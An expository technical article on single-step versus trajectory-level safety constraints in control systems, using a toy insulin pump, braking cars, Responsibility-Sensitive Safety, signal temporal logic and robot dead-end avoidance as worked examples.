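# Single-step and trajectory-level safety constraints in closed-loop cyber-physical systems

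## Closed loops, trajectories and what a safety constraint can say

A cyber-physical system is software that senses and acts on a physical process, such as a power grid, an aircraft or a traffic network. Most run as closed loops, in which a controller acts, the process responds, a sensor measures the response, and the controller uses the measurement to choose its next action.

Safety requirements for such systems take two basic forms. A *single-step constraint* is a condition that an engineer can test using only the current state and the proposed action, such as a limit on a single dose or on the steering angle. A *trajectory-level property* is true or false of a whole run, for example that the total dose over a day stays under a cap. A system can meet its single-step constraint at every step and still violate the trajectory-level property, because the effects of separate actions overlap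 and arrive late. Control engineers, computer scientists and, more recently, people who work on AI governance have each tried to write requirements that rule out this failure.

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* defines control as open-loop if the controller computes its action without measuring the output it controls, as a toaster on a timer does, and closed-loop if it feeds that measurement back into the computation, as a thermostat does. Feedback lets the thermostat compensate for an open window, but it also complicates control because the controller's measurements partly reflect its own past actions. If those actions take time to work, the measurements don't yet show their full effect.

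### An insulin pump that corrects every hour

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and many people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or none of it, wear a pump that delivers it. Take a deliberately crude pump. Once an hour it reads glucose, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and gives a correction if the reading is above a target of 110. One unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL in total, but slowly: a fifth of the fall, 10 mg/dL, comes in each of the next five hours. The dosing rule is

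dose = (glucose − 110) / 50, with a floor of 0 and a cap of 3 units.

These toy numbers keep the arithmetic easy and are not a guide to dosing anyone. The rule seems careful here because it has a hard cap and no single dose could, by itself, take glucose below 110. Here is the run from a starting glucose of 260, with no meals.

| Hour | Glucose (mg/dL) | Dose (units) | Fall still to come from earlier doses (mg/dL) |
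|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 230 | 2.4 | 120 |
| 2 | 176 | 1.32 | 186 |
| 3 | 108.8 | 0 | 184.8 |
| 4 | 41.6 | 0 | 117.6 |

At hour four, glucose is about 42. The American Diabetes Association classifies anything under 54 as level 2 hypoglycaemia, the range in which low glucose starts to impair the brain. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*, a 2026 study of the limits at which hospitals alert a doctor, puts readings of 45 and below in the "extreme risk zone".

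Every dose passed its check, but the total was too large. Lowering glucose from 260 to 110 mg/dL, a fall of 150, would have taken 3 units, and the pump gave 6.72. Each hour it read a glucose level that did not yet reflect most of the insulin already in the body, and it dosed for the whole remaining gap again. If the calculation continues past hour four, glucose falls below zero. By then the model no longer describes a real patient, because it is linear and leaves out the liver and any sugar the patient would take.

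Clinicians call the real version of this failure insulin stacking. Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues (2026), in *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*, recommend that hospital staff give a rapid-acting correction only if more than three hours have passed since the last rapid-acting dose. They also want staff to learn to respond to high-glucose alarms rather than to every chance look at the monitor. The statement covers adults in hospital who are not critically ill, and the panel grades the three-hour rule as expert opinion. It also says that worry about stacking has held back the use of continuous glucose monitors in hospitals. A reading every few minutes gives staff many more occasions to correct before the previous dose has taken full effect.

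The five equal slices simplify the action of real insulin, which normally peaks after an hour and fades over about six hours, according to *Feature Transformation for Efficient Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* gives a duration of between two and eight hours. A more realistic curve would change the numbers in the table but not the mechanism.

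### States, runs and the sets they stay in

The pump's *action* is the hourly dose. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define a *state* as a minimal and complete set of variables that determines the system, and glucose alone does not determine the toy system. Suppose two people both have a glucose of 176 mg/dL and neither gets any more insulin. One has no insulin still acting and stays at 176. The other is at hour two of the run above, with 186 mg/dL of fall still to come, and will be under 54 three hours later. Since a dose works for five hours, the state of the toy system is five numbers: the current glucose and the last four doses.

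Pump makers summarise past doses as insulin on board, an estimate of how much insulin is still active. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* gives an example in which the duration of action is set at four hours, so a dose of 10 units delivered two hours ago counts as 5 units on board.

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run, so the table shows at least the first four hours of one. The pump's single-step constraint consists of two limits on the dose, the cap and the formula, and uses only one of the five numbers in the state. A check that used all five would still be a single-step constraint. Real dose calculators use more than one, as when the formula in *AIDCare* subtracts insulin on board.

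Trajectory-level properties for the same pump could include "glucose never falls below 54", "the pump gives no more than 4 units in any five hours" and "glucose is under 180 within six hours" (the limits of 4 units and six hours are again toy numbers). The failing run violates the first two and satisfies the third four hours before the deadline. An evaluator who measured only how quickly the pump lowered high glucose would have rated the run well.

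"Never below 54" can be tested on each glucose reading as it comes in, but the test detects only that glucose has already fallen below 54. It does not identify the dose that will cause the fall, so the constraint is not a single-step one, even though it may look like one.

The *reachable set* contains every state that a permitted run can reach from the starting state. If the pump must follow the formula exactly, only one run starts from 260, and the reachable set is the states along it. If the formula is instead an upper limit, the pump may give any dose up to it. It may give 3 units once and stop, which brings glucose to 110 after five hours and leaves it there, or it may repeat the run in the table. After four hours glucose can be anywhere from 41.6 to 260. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, considers the set of states reachable within t steps, which never shrinks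 as t increases. For the pump, the lowest glucose in that set is 230 after one hour, 176 after two, 108.8 after three and 41.6 after four. An engineer who computed only three hours ahead would therefore find nothing wrong.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves under its controller. A trivial example for the pump is the set of states with glucose between 54 and 110 and no insulin on board, where the rule gives no insulin and the state stays the same. The set of all states with glucose at or above 54 is not invariant, because glucose falls below 54 between hours three and four.

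Control engineering has a standard way to treat this difference between satisfying a constraint now and continuing to satisfy it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls the states that satisfy the constraint now the constraint set, and reserves the name "safe set" for an invariant set inside it. Its example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but braking cannot keep it there. *Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety* (Kim, Arcak and colleagues, 2016) draws the same distinction for groups of vehicles.

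For the pump, the equivalent of being two feet from the wall comes at hour two, when glucose is 176, well above target, but it is too late to prevent a low. If someone switches the pump off then, the next three readings are 122, 68 and 14, because insulin already given cannot be removed. The last chance was at hour one, with glucose at 230, when a dose of zero would have let it settle at 110. The pump therefore gave the decisive dose three hours before the low appeared, while glucose was still high enough to trigger more insulin. Hobbs and colleagues add that invariance, and with it safety, is a property of the closed loop and has no meaning without a controller. The same body that ends up at 42 under the hourly rule is safe with a pump that gives 3 units once and then stops.

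### Safety and liveness

The terms for sorting trajectory-level properties come from computer science. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties to be proved about programs that run several processes at once into two classes. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. Lamport later described safety as what the program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

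Lamport's method for proving safety is closely related to the invariant set. One of his examples is a buffer with room for b messages, which one process fills and another empties. To show that the number of messages always stays between 0 and b, he attaches assertions to the points in the program and verifies that they hold at the start and that any single step from a state where they hold leads to another such state. Checking each process by itself is not enough, because a step by one process can falsify an assertion that the other relies on. Lamport therefore has to prove separately that no step does. The doses in the failing run interact in much the same way, since each is correct by itself but the insulin from the others makes it wrong.

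Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the two classes formal definitions. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. Then:

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning α such that, for every continuation β, the sequence αβ is also outside P.
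- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β that puts αβ in P.

A safety violation therefore has a finite *bad prefix*, an initial part of the run after which no continuation can satisfy the constraint. For "glucose never falls below 54", the bad prefix is the five readings in the table, and a recovery at hour six doesn't undo the violation. A liveness violation has no bad prefix, because the required event could still happen later. Someone monitoring a system in operation sees only the beginning of a run, so they can detect a safety violation but can't confirm a liveness violation.

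Traffic signals have both safety and liveness requirements. "Two crossing streams of traffic never have a green light at the same time" is a safety property, and a recording that ends at the first moment of double green proves a violation. "Every pedestrian who presses the button eventually gets a green light" is a liveness property. Even an hour's wait doesn't prove a violation, since the light may change in the next second. Adding a deadline, say two minutes, makes the requirement a safety property, because the bad prefix is complete once two minutes have passed without a green. Physical equipment often has such deadlines, so many requirements that an engineer would describe as "it has to respond" are safety properties in the technical sense.

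Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In practice, a system can easily satisfy the safety property alone by doing nothing. Traffic signals stuck on red in all directions never show green to conflicting traffic. An insulin pump that never delivers a dose never causes low blood glucose, but it leaves its wearer's glucose at 260 mg/dL. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cars that avoid a collision by standing still.

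### Where to place the constraint

Engineers who build safety filters place the requirement on each step. The filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe takes the current state and the controller's desired action, then either passes that action on or replaces it with the closest safe action. A second view, following Lamport and Alpern and Schneider, places the requirement on the whole trajectory, so a total, a count or a delay can make a run unacceptable. A third view places it on the conditions that the system and the institutions around it can reach. In *The Social Responsibility Stack*, Basir (2025) treats the users and organisations around an AI system as part of what the controller has to govern. Basir (2026) calls a system responsible only if no sequence of permitted actions leads to a condition that society has ruled out.

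## The case for constraints on each step

The hourly pump failed under a constraint that used only one of the five numbers in its state. An engineer who prefers step constraints would answer that this was the wrong constraint. A single-step constraint can protect the whole run if the pump subtracts the fall still to come from the glucose reading before it applies the formula. The pump then gives 3 units at hour zero. At hour one it reads 230, subtracts 120, gets 110 and gives nothing, and the same happens every hour after that.

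The constraint on the insulin pump works because a pump that obeys it now can always obey it again an hour later, if necessary by giving no insulin. Any constraint with that property protects a run of any length, by the kind of induction Lamport used for programs. If the run starts in a state that satisfies the constraint, no step can be the first to break it, so there is no need to examine long runs or decide how many hours ahead to look.

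### Stopping before a wall

Suppose the car driving towards a wall in the earlier example can brake at up to b metres per second squared. "The car is not touching the wall" fails as a step constraint because braking changes the speed at once but the distance only through the speed. By the time this constraint starts to limit the car's actions, no action can prevent a collision.

A car braking at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. A better rule therefore permits an action only if it leaves the car at least v²/(2b) from the wall. At 20 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², that distance is 400/12, or 33.3 metres.

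To see why the induction holds, let h be the spare distance, d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall and v²/(2b) is the stopping distance. When the car brakes fully, both distances shrink by the distance travelled, so h stays the same. A car with h at or above zero therefore always has at least one action, full braking, that keeps h from falling below zero.

The rule is also no stricter than necessary, because a car with h below zero will hit the wall whatever it does. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a vehicle with limited thrust. They call a set *control invariant* if some admissible controller can keep the system inside it. The largest such set within the constraint is the *viability kernel*.

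### Building the largest safe set by deletion

Few systems have a formula as simple as the car's, but engineers can compute the set iteratively. They start with every state that satisfies the constraint, then delete each state from which no action keeps the system inside the remaining set under every possible disturbance. Those deletions may leave other states without such an action, so they repeat the process until no more states need to be deleted.

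In a toy version on a grid, a car moves toward a wall at 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step the driver may change the speed by one, and the car then moves at the new speed. If the car was already moving when the step began, the wet road may carry it one cell further. The table gives the smallest number of free cells between the car and the wall that survives each round.

| Speed at start of step | Before deletion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
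|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

At speed 3, the car may move three cells even if the driver brakes, so the first round deletes distances 0, 1 and 2. The second round deletes distances 3 and 4, because from there the car could end up at speed 2 with zero or one free cells, and the first round has already deleted those states. The fourth round changes nothing, and the resulting step constraint holds however the car slides.

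Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026) prove in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* that on a finite grid this procedure always ends at the largest control invariant set. It ends because the grid has only finitely many states to delete, and it never deletes too much because any control invariant set inside the constraint survives every round. On a continuous state space, the rounds may approach the largest set without reaching it, according to *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020), although modified versions stop after finitely many rounds with an approximation as close as the engineer wants.

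The amount of computation grows steeply with the number of state variables. With a thousand values for each variable, a grid has a billion cells for three variables and a billion billion for six. Sonmez and colleagues avoid much of this computation for *monotone* systems, in which a state that starts out worse stays worse. They store one threshold per column of the grid, as the table above does, and find it by binary search. On three-variable grids, they computed the set for 10⁹ cells in under 50 milliseconds and for 10¹⁴ cells in under two minutes.

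One test case is adaptive cruise control. The state consists of the gap between two cars and their speeds, and the disturbance includes braking by the car in front. The method would not generally fit a car that must also keep clear of another car behind it, because speeding up shrinks the gap in front and widens the gap behind.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

If time is continuous, engineers can check a candidate set only at its boundary. They can describe the set with a function h that is zero on the boundary and positive inside. By Nagumo's theorem (1942), under suitable smoothness conditions, the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the boundary. The system cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary, so its behaviour further inside does not matter. For the car at the wall, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), where a is the acceleration, so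 on the boundary only full braking keeps h from decreasing.

Nagumo's condition would let the car accelerate right up to the boundary and then brake as hard as it can. A digital controller acts at intervals and could pass the boundary between two of them. A *control barrier function* deals with this by restricting how fast h may fall everywhere in the set. In discrete time the condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with γ above 0 and at most 1.

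Under the definition in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), h qualifies only if every state in the set has at least one available action that meets this condition. The number γ is the share of the remaining margin that the system may use up in one step. At γ = 1 the system may go straight to the boundary, and smaller values slow its approach. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) shows by induction that after k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so h never becomes negative if it starts nonnegative.

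At each step, a safety filter solves a small optimisation problem, with this condition as the constraint, to find the safe action closest to the one the controller proposes. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, with b = 6, and its controller would have it coast for the next half second. Coasting would leave it 30 metres from the wall, but it needs 33.3 metres to stop. With γ = 1, the filter replaces coasting with braking at about 1.9 m/s². With γ = 0.2, it brakes at about 5.1 m/s², because the car may then use up only a fifth of its spare 6.7 metres in that step.

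An aircraft has several control surfaces, so its safety filter must also divide the correction among them. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) minimises the weighted squared change to the commands, subject to one safety inequality and upper and lower limits on each actuator. It first tests whether any command within those limits can satisfy the inequality, by setting every actuator to whichever limit helps most.

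The procedure spreads any correction across the actuators according to how much each one helps and how heavily the designer has weighted changes to it. When an actuator reaches its limit, the procedure holds it there and divides the remaining correction among the others. If the original command was within the limits, this takes at most n passes for n actuators. When a general-purpose solver stops without an answer, engineers may not know whether no safe command exists or the solver failed. In exact arithmetic, this procedure removes that doubt.

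The filter's guarantee also does not depend on the controller behind it, which may be a person or a neural network that nobody can verify. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the controller without repeating the safety proof. For a system whose software changes often, this is probably the best practical argument for step constraints.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Traffic is a harder case because other drivers choose their own actions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of step rules for traffic, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

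Their first argument for rules is the amount of driving that testing would require. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again. They also want to exclude "butterfly effects", in which a seemingly innocent action leads much later to an accident that is the car's fault, because a rule that allows them may be impossible to verify.

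The simplest RSS rule concerns one car following another in a single lane. The smallest safe gap is

v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂), or zero if that is negative.

Here v₁ is the rear car's speed and v₂ the front car's. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b₁ or more, while the front car brakes at b₂ at most. For example, both cars might travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s².

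| Term | What it covers | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ρ | Rear car's travel at its present speed during the response time | 20.0 |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel if it accelerates during that time | 1.0 |
| (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) | Gentle braking from 22 m/s to a stop | 60.5 |
| −v₂²/(2b₂) | Front car's travel as it brakes hard | −25.0 |
| Total | Smallest safe gap | 56.5 |

The gap depends heavily on the response time. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values with the same accelerations but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which reduces the gap at these speeds to 34.1 metres.

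The rear car may drive freely while the gap is safe. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake by at least b₁ until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The proof divides the drive into stretches that each begin and end with a safe gap. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. While it is unsafe, the rear car is making the response that the safe gap was calculated to allow for. Each stretch is therefore free of collisions and ends in a safe state, from which the next stretch begins.

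The formula compares positions only at the start and after both cars have stopped, which is enough only if b₁ is smaller than b₂. Hasuo calls that assumption crucial. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s², the lorry ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s², and the response time is zero. The formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. With that gap, the car would hit the lorry while both were still moving, because it needs to close 12.5 metres before their speeds match.

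Hasuo also noted in 2022 that people had so far written the proofs of RSS rules by hand, and suggested checking them by machine with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) did this for cars travelling in a lane and proved that they do not collide.

RSS guarantees that a car will not cause an accident, but not that it will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define cause through the rules. Two cars that both respond properly cannot collide, so if they do collide, at least one failed to respond properly and is responsible. Blame in RSS therefore means breaking a local rule at an identifiable time. To assign it, an investigator finds the moment when the situation became dangerous and checks what each car did from then on. The rules are meant to formalise the "duty of care" in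 tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

### What the method still lacks

The induction is valid, so critics have to question whether engineers can find a suitable h and whether the induction's assumptions hold on the road. Finding h is often the hardest part. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) regard computing the full set of safe states as generally intractable, and their method instead checks a backup trajectory during operation.

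Engineers can usually certify a smaller set, but a filter built for that set confines the system to it. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) joins several small sets into a larger one. The union of control invariant sets is also control invariant, but a filter cannot impose all the barrier conditions at once, because an action that satisfies each condition is guaranteed to exist only inside that condition's set. *SafeSpace* therefore adds a variable that relaxes the conditions that do not currently determine safety. In simulations of spacecraft with weak thrusters, the joined sets gave a much larger safe region than the standard method.

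Actuator limits can make a barrier condition impossible to meet. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) treats a vehicle with unlimited acceleration that must avoid certain combinations of position and velocity, which form an ellipse on a graph of velocity against position. The filter has a solution from every state outside the ellipse. But at position 0 and velocity 1 (in the example's units), on the edge of the ellipse, the vehicle must accelerate at a rate of at least 0.5 to stay out. If its motor is too weak for that, no available action meets the condition. Autenrieb and colleagues include actuator limits, but they warn that having a solution now does not establish that one will exist later. Their test can detect when an aircraft has run out of safe commands, but ruling this out beforehand still requires a proof that h is a valid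 barrier function under those limits.

Having several constraints creates a similar difficulty, because there may be no action that satisfies all of them even when each can be satisfied on its own. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) observe in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* that most of the theory covers only one constraint. They prove that upper and lower limits on several outputs are always compatible if the inputs can steer each output independently, and they demonstrate the result on a simulated quadrotor. Their result does not account for actuator limits, which Autenrieb and colleagues handle, but only for one safety constraint.

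RSS avoids part of this problem by design. On roads where all lanes share the same geometry, each nearby car sets an upper limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the constraints could conflict if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because the car in front might be braking.

Each of these proofs applies to a model of the system. Suppose the road to the wall is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 6. If it starts to brake 33.3 metres from the wall, it needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 11.5 m/s, although every action up to that point passed its computer's check. Engineers can design for the wet road, but the car must then start braking 50 metres from the wall in all weather.

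*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) works out the effect of smaller errors. If model error can lower h by up to e at each step, the system is guaranteed only to keep h at or above −e/γ. With toy values of e = 0.5 metres and γ = 0.2, it may overshoot the limit by up to 2.5 metres. A smaller γ makes the filter more cautious if the model is exact, but it also lets more error build up. If engineers know e, they can move the limit back by e/γ to compensate.

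RSS has the same problem with the choice of b₂. If the front car brakes harder than b₂, the proof no longer applies. If b₂ is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, and the required gap in the worked case rises to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, so part of the safety case depends on a public decision about what drivers may assume about one another.

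Hasuo adds that sensors may misjudge positions or fail to recognise objects, and that each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof. He suggests using the existing rules in a filter, which would at least protect the car in the scenarios they cover.

Finally, agents that are each safe can block one another. Suppose two cars reach a crossing together, and each may enter only if it is certain that the other will stay out. Both obey the constraint, so both stop and neither gets across. Yang and Shen (2022), in *A Minimax Framework for Two-Agent Scheduling with Inertial Constraints*, study a crossing where one agent cannot count on the other to cooperate. Their agent starts far enough away to stop in time, by the same v²/(2b) condition as at the wall, and their policy has a safety guarantee. But they also assume that the other agent will have cleared the crossing by some fixed time, which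 is false when two agents each wait for the other.

A defender of step constraints can fairly reply that deadlock is a failure of liveness, and that safety rules are not meant to guarantee progress. Where routes cross, RSS uses right of way, which determines who goes first if one road has priority. If neither does, the cars need another way to break the tie. They could let whichever car has waited longest go first, but that requires knowing how long each car has waited, which can't be determined from their current positions and speeds.

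## The case for constraints on whole trajectories

Many ordinary requirements depend on what has happened so far in a run, such as how long a car has waited at a crossing. A regulator may cap a total, set a deadline or give a system a certain time to recover. Engineers who favour trajectory-level constraints want to state such requirements as the regulator did. If they turn them into single-step rules at the outset, later readers see only those and can't easily check whether the rules still enforce the original requirements.

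*SaSTL* (Ma, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) gives some idea of how common these requirements are. Of the 1,000 quantitative requirements it collects from the laws, codes and standards of large cities, 343 include a deadline or a time interval. One limits idling beside a New York school to one minute. Another prohibits vehicles from emitting visible smoke for more than ten consecutive seconds, so an inspector who looks for only an instant may see smoke but can't establish a violation. The other 657 mention no time, which usually means "always", as with a noise limit of 50 decibels. Most of the sample therefore limits the state at each moment. Even these requirements aren't necessarily single-step constraints, for the same reason that "never below 54" was not one for the insulin pump.

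### Signal temporal logic and its robustness score

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, such as q ≤ 20 for a queue of at most 20 cars. Two operators then add time. G φ means that φ holds at every moment from now on, and F≤b φ means that φ holds at some moment within the next b units of time. With toy limits, a city could write two requirements for a junction:

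- G (request ⇒ F≤60 green), with time in seconds. Whenever an emergency vehicle requests a green light, it gets one within 60 seconds.
- G F≤5 (q ≤ 20), with time in minutes. At every moment, the queue is at or below 20 cars at some point in the next five minutes, so it never exceeds its limit for more than five minutes.

An engineer can evaluate such a formula as true or false, or compute a *robustness* score that measures the margin. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) give the scoring rules in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. The score of q ≤ 20 is 20 − q. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. G takes the smallest score over its period, and F takes the largest. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), a run satisfies the formula if the score is positive and violates it if the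 score is negative, while a score of zero is inconclusive.

The table applies the queue requirement to nine toy readings, one per minute. For each minute, the last column applies F by taking the largest margin from that minute to five minutes later. The column stops at minute 3 because later windows run past the end of the data.

| Minute | Cars in queue | Margin (20 − q) | Largest margin within five minutes |
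|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 23 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 26 | −6 | 3 |
| 3 | 24 | −4 | 5 |
| 4 | 22 | −2 | |
| 5 | 17 | 3 | |
| 6 | 21 | −1 | |
| 7 | 25 | −5 | |
| 8 | 15 | 5 | |

G then takes the smallest number in the last column, so the score is 3. The junction passes, and it would still pass if every count were wrong by fewer than three cars. The result depends on minute 5, because the score would have been −1 if 21 cars had been waiting then. The simpler rule "never more than 20 cars" scores −6 on the same readings, so the trajectory-level requirement is more lenient here.

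A margin measured in cars doesn't apply to the green-light requirement, because a light is either green or not. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) distinguishes spatial robustness, such as a margin in cars, from *time robustness*, which is how much earlier or later events could happen without changing whether the requirement is met. If the light turns green 58 seconds after the request, the junction meets its 60-second deadline with two seconds to spare.

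The usual score also has a weakness. It depends on a single reading, so one long jam and twenty equally bad ones receive the same score. The queue formula is also easy to satisfy. In the table, the queue exceeds its limit in six of the nine readings, yet the junction passes because of one brief dip.

### Totals and budgets

A city that objects to this needs a limit on total time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an operator for such limits. If the city wants the queue within its limit in at least five of the nine readings, the score is the fifth-largest margin, which is −2, so the junction fails. For readings at fixed intervals, an engineer could express the same requirement in ordinary STL by listing every set of five readings that would be enough, so Chen and colleagues' statement that ordinary STL cannot express such a total is a little too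 strong. But nine readings give 126 such sets, and the list for a day of readings would be unusably long.

One test case is an artificial pancreas, an insulin pump linked to a glucose sensor. In a simulated day, glucose rises above 180 mg/dL three times, for 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The requirement allows glucose to be above 180 for less than 360 minutes, a quarter of the day. No single episode exceeds the limit, but the third brings the total to 380 minutes.

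Clinicians judge real automated insulin delivery in a similar way. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* compares age groups against the recommended targets of at least 70% of time in the glucose range and under 4% of time below it. Four per cent of a day is almost 58 minutes, and the target does not limit how low glucose may fall in that time. A constraint on a total therefore usually needs a second limit on how bad any one moment may be.

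Electricity rules often combine single-step and trajectory-level limits. The IEEE 1547 standard, as Chen and colleagues describe it, forbids small generators from ever pushing grid voltage above twice its normal peak. They may cause voltages above 1.7 times the peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute, and above 1.3 times for at most 16 milliseconds. The EU's 2017 regulation on grid operation sets similar limits on frequency. In Continental Europe, frequency should normally stay within 50 millihertz of its set value, but the target allows up to 15,000 minutes a year outside that range, about 2.9% of the time. A single-step limit of 50 millihertz would make every such excursion a violation. The regulation also sets a maximum instantaneous deviation of 800 millihertz and gives operators 15 minutes to restore frequency.

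### How small risks add up

The probability of failure also accumulates over steps. If each step has an independent one in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in under 17 minutes. Keeping the risk over the whole run to 1% would require a risk per step of about one in a million, and a run ten times as long would require about one in ten million. Judging whether a given risk per step is acceptable therefore requires knowing how long the system will run.

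The 63% figure assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If a single hidden fault causes every failure, all the failures may fall in the same few runs, and the risk for a whole run could be as low as one in 10,000. If no run contains more than one failure, the risk could be as high as 100%. When a step constraint comes with a proof of invariance, such as one based on a control barrier function, there is no risk per step to add up as long as the model holds. But every drive carries the chance that the road is more slippery than the model assumes.

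A robot's error at one step can also make later steps riskier. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, describes how a planning mistake can do no harm until the robot touches something much later. The robot may look competent at each step while the danger grows. The survey therefore defines safety to include keeping the task in a state from which the robot can recover.

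One way to control the sum is a budget on expected cost. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. A *constrained* Markov decision process gives each step a reward r and a cost c, and the designer looks for a controller that

maximises E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d,

where E is the average over possible runs and d is the budget. If each failure costs 1 and d is 0.01, the risks of all the steps may add up to at most 0.01. The chance of any failure in the run is then at most 1%, whether or not the failures are independent.

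The controller can divide this budget unevenly across steps. It might accept a single risk of one in 200 to let an ambulance through, and take almost no risk for the rest of the run. A cap of one in a million on every step would forbid that action, although it allows roughly the same total risk over 10,000 steps. The budget can also permit actual violations. If it allows an average of five minutes of overlong queues a day, the controller may exceed the queue limit for ten minutes on half of all days.

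This approach limits only the average, so a limit of five minutes a day allows 500 minutes on one day in a hundred and none on the others. If a day like that is unacceptable, the designer has to limit each run as well.

### Requirements that compare runs

An expected-cost budget limits an average over possible runs, so it is not strictly a property of a single run, and one high-cost day does not prove that the average is too high. Some fairness requirements also depend on more than one run. Suppose an ambulance from one district waits 20 seconds for a green light, while in an otherwise identical run an ambulance from another district waits 55 seconds. Both runs meet the 60-second deadline, and the unequal treatment appears only when someone compares them.

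Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of runs. Each run either belongs to the set or doesn't, regardless of the other runs, so a property in this sense cannot require that two journeys be treated equally. Computer scientists call a requirement on a collection of runs a *hyperproperty*, formally a set of sets of runs. STL formulas also apply to individual runs, as Tumova and colleagues note, so a formula about one journey cannot express equal treatment. However, a tester can simulate the two journeys side by side and treat the pair as one larger run.

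### Safe actions that lead to dead ends

A robot can also pass every local check and still lose its chance of finishing the job. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) study robots controlled by vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They call an action a *safe dead end* if it passes the local safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of completing the task safely. This is a weaker notion than the point of no return for the car at the wall, where no controller could have helped, because a different policy might still get the robot out of a safe dead end.

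To avoid dead ends, they derive a formula that weights each action by the safe futures it leaves open. The new probability of an action a is proportional to

π(a) × exp(βR − λC) × Z(a).

Here π(a) is the probability the original policy assigns to action a. R and C are the action's own reward and cost, and β and λ are their weights. Z(a) is an average over the possible futures after a if the same policy keeps choosing actions. A future that fails to complete the task safely contributes zero, and any other contributes exp(βR′ − λC′), where R′ and C′ are its remaining reward and cost. If β and λ are both zero, Z(a) is the probability of safe completion after a.

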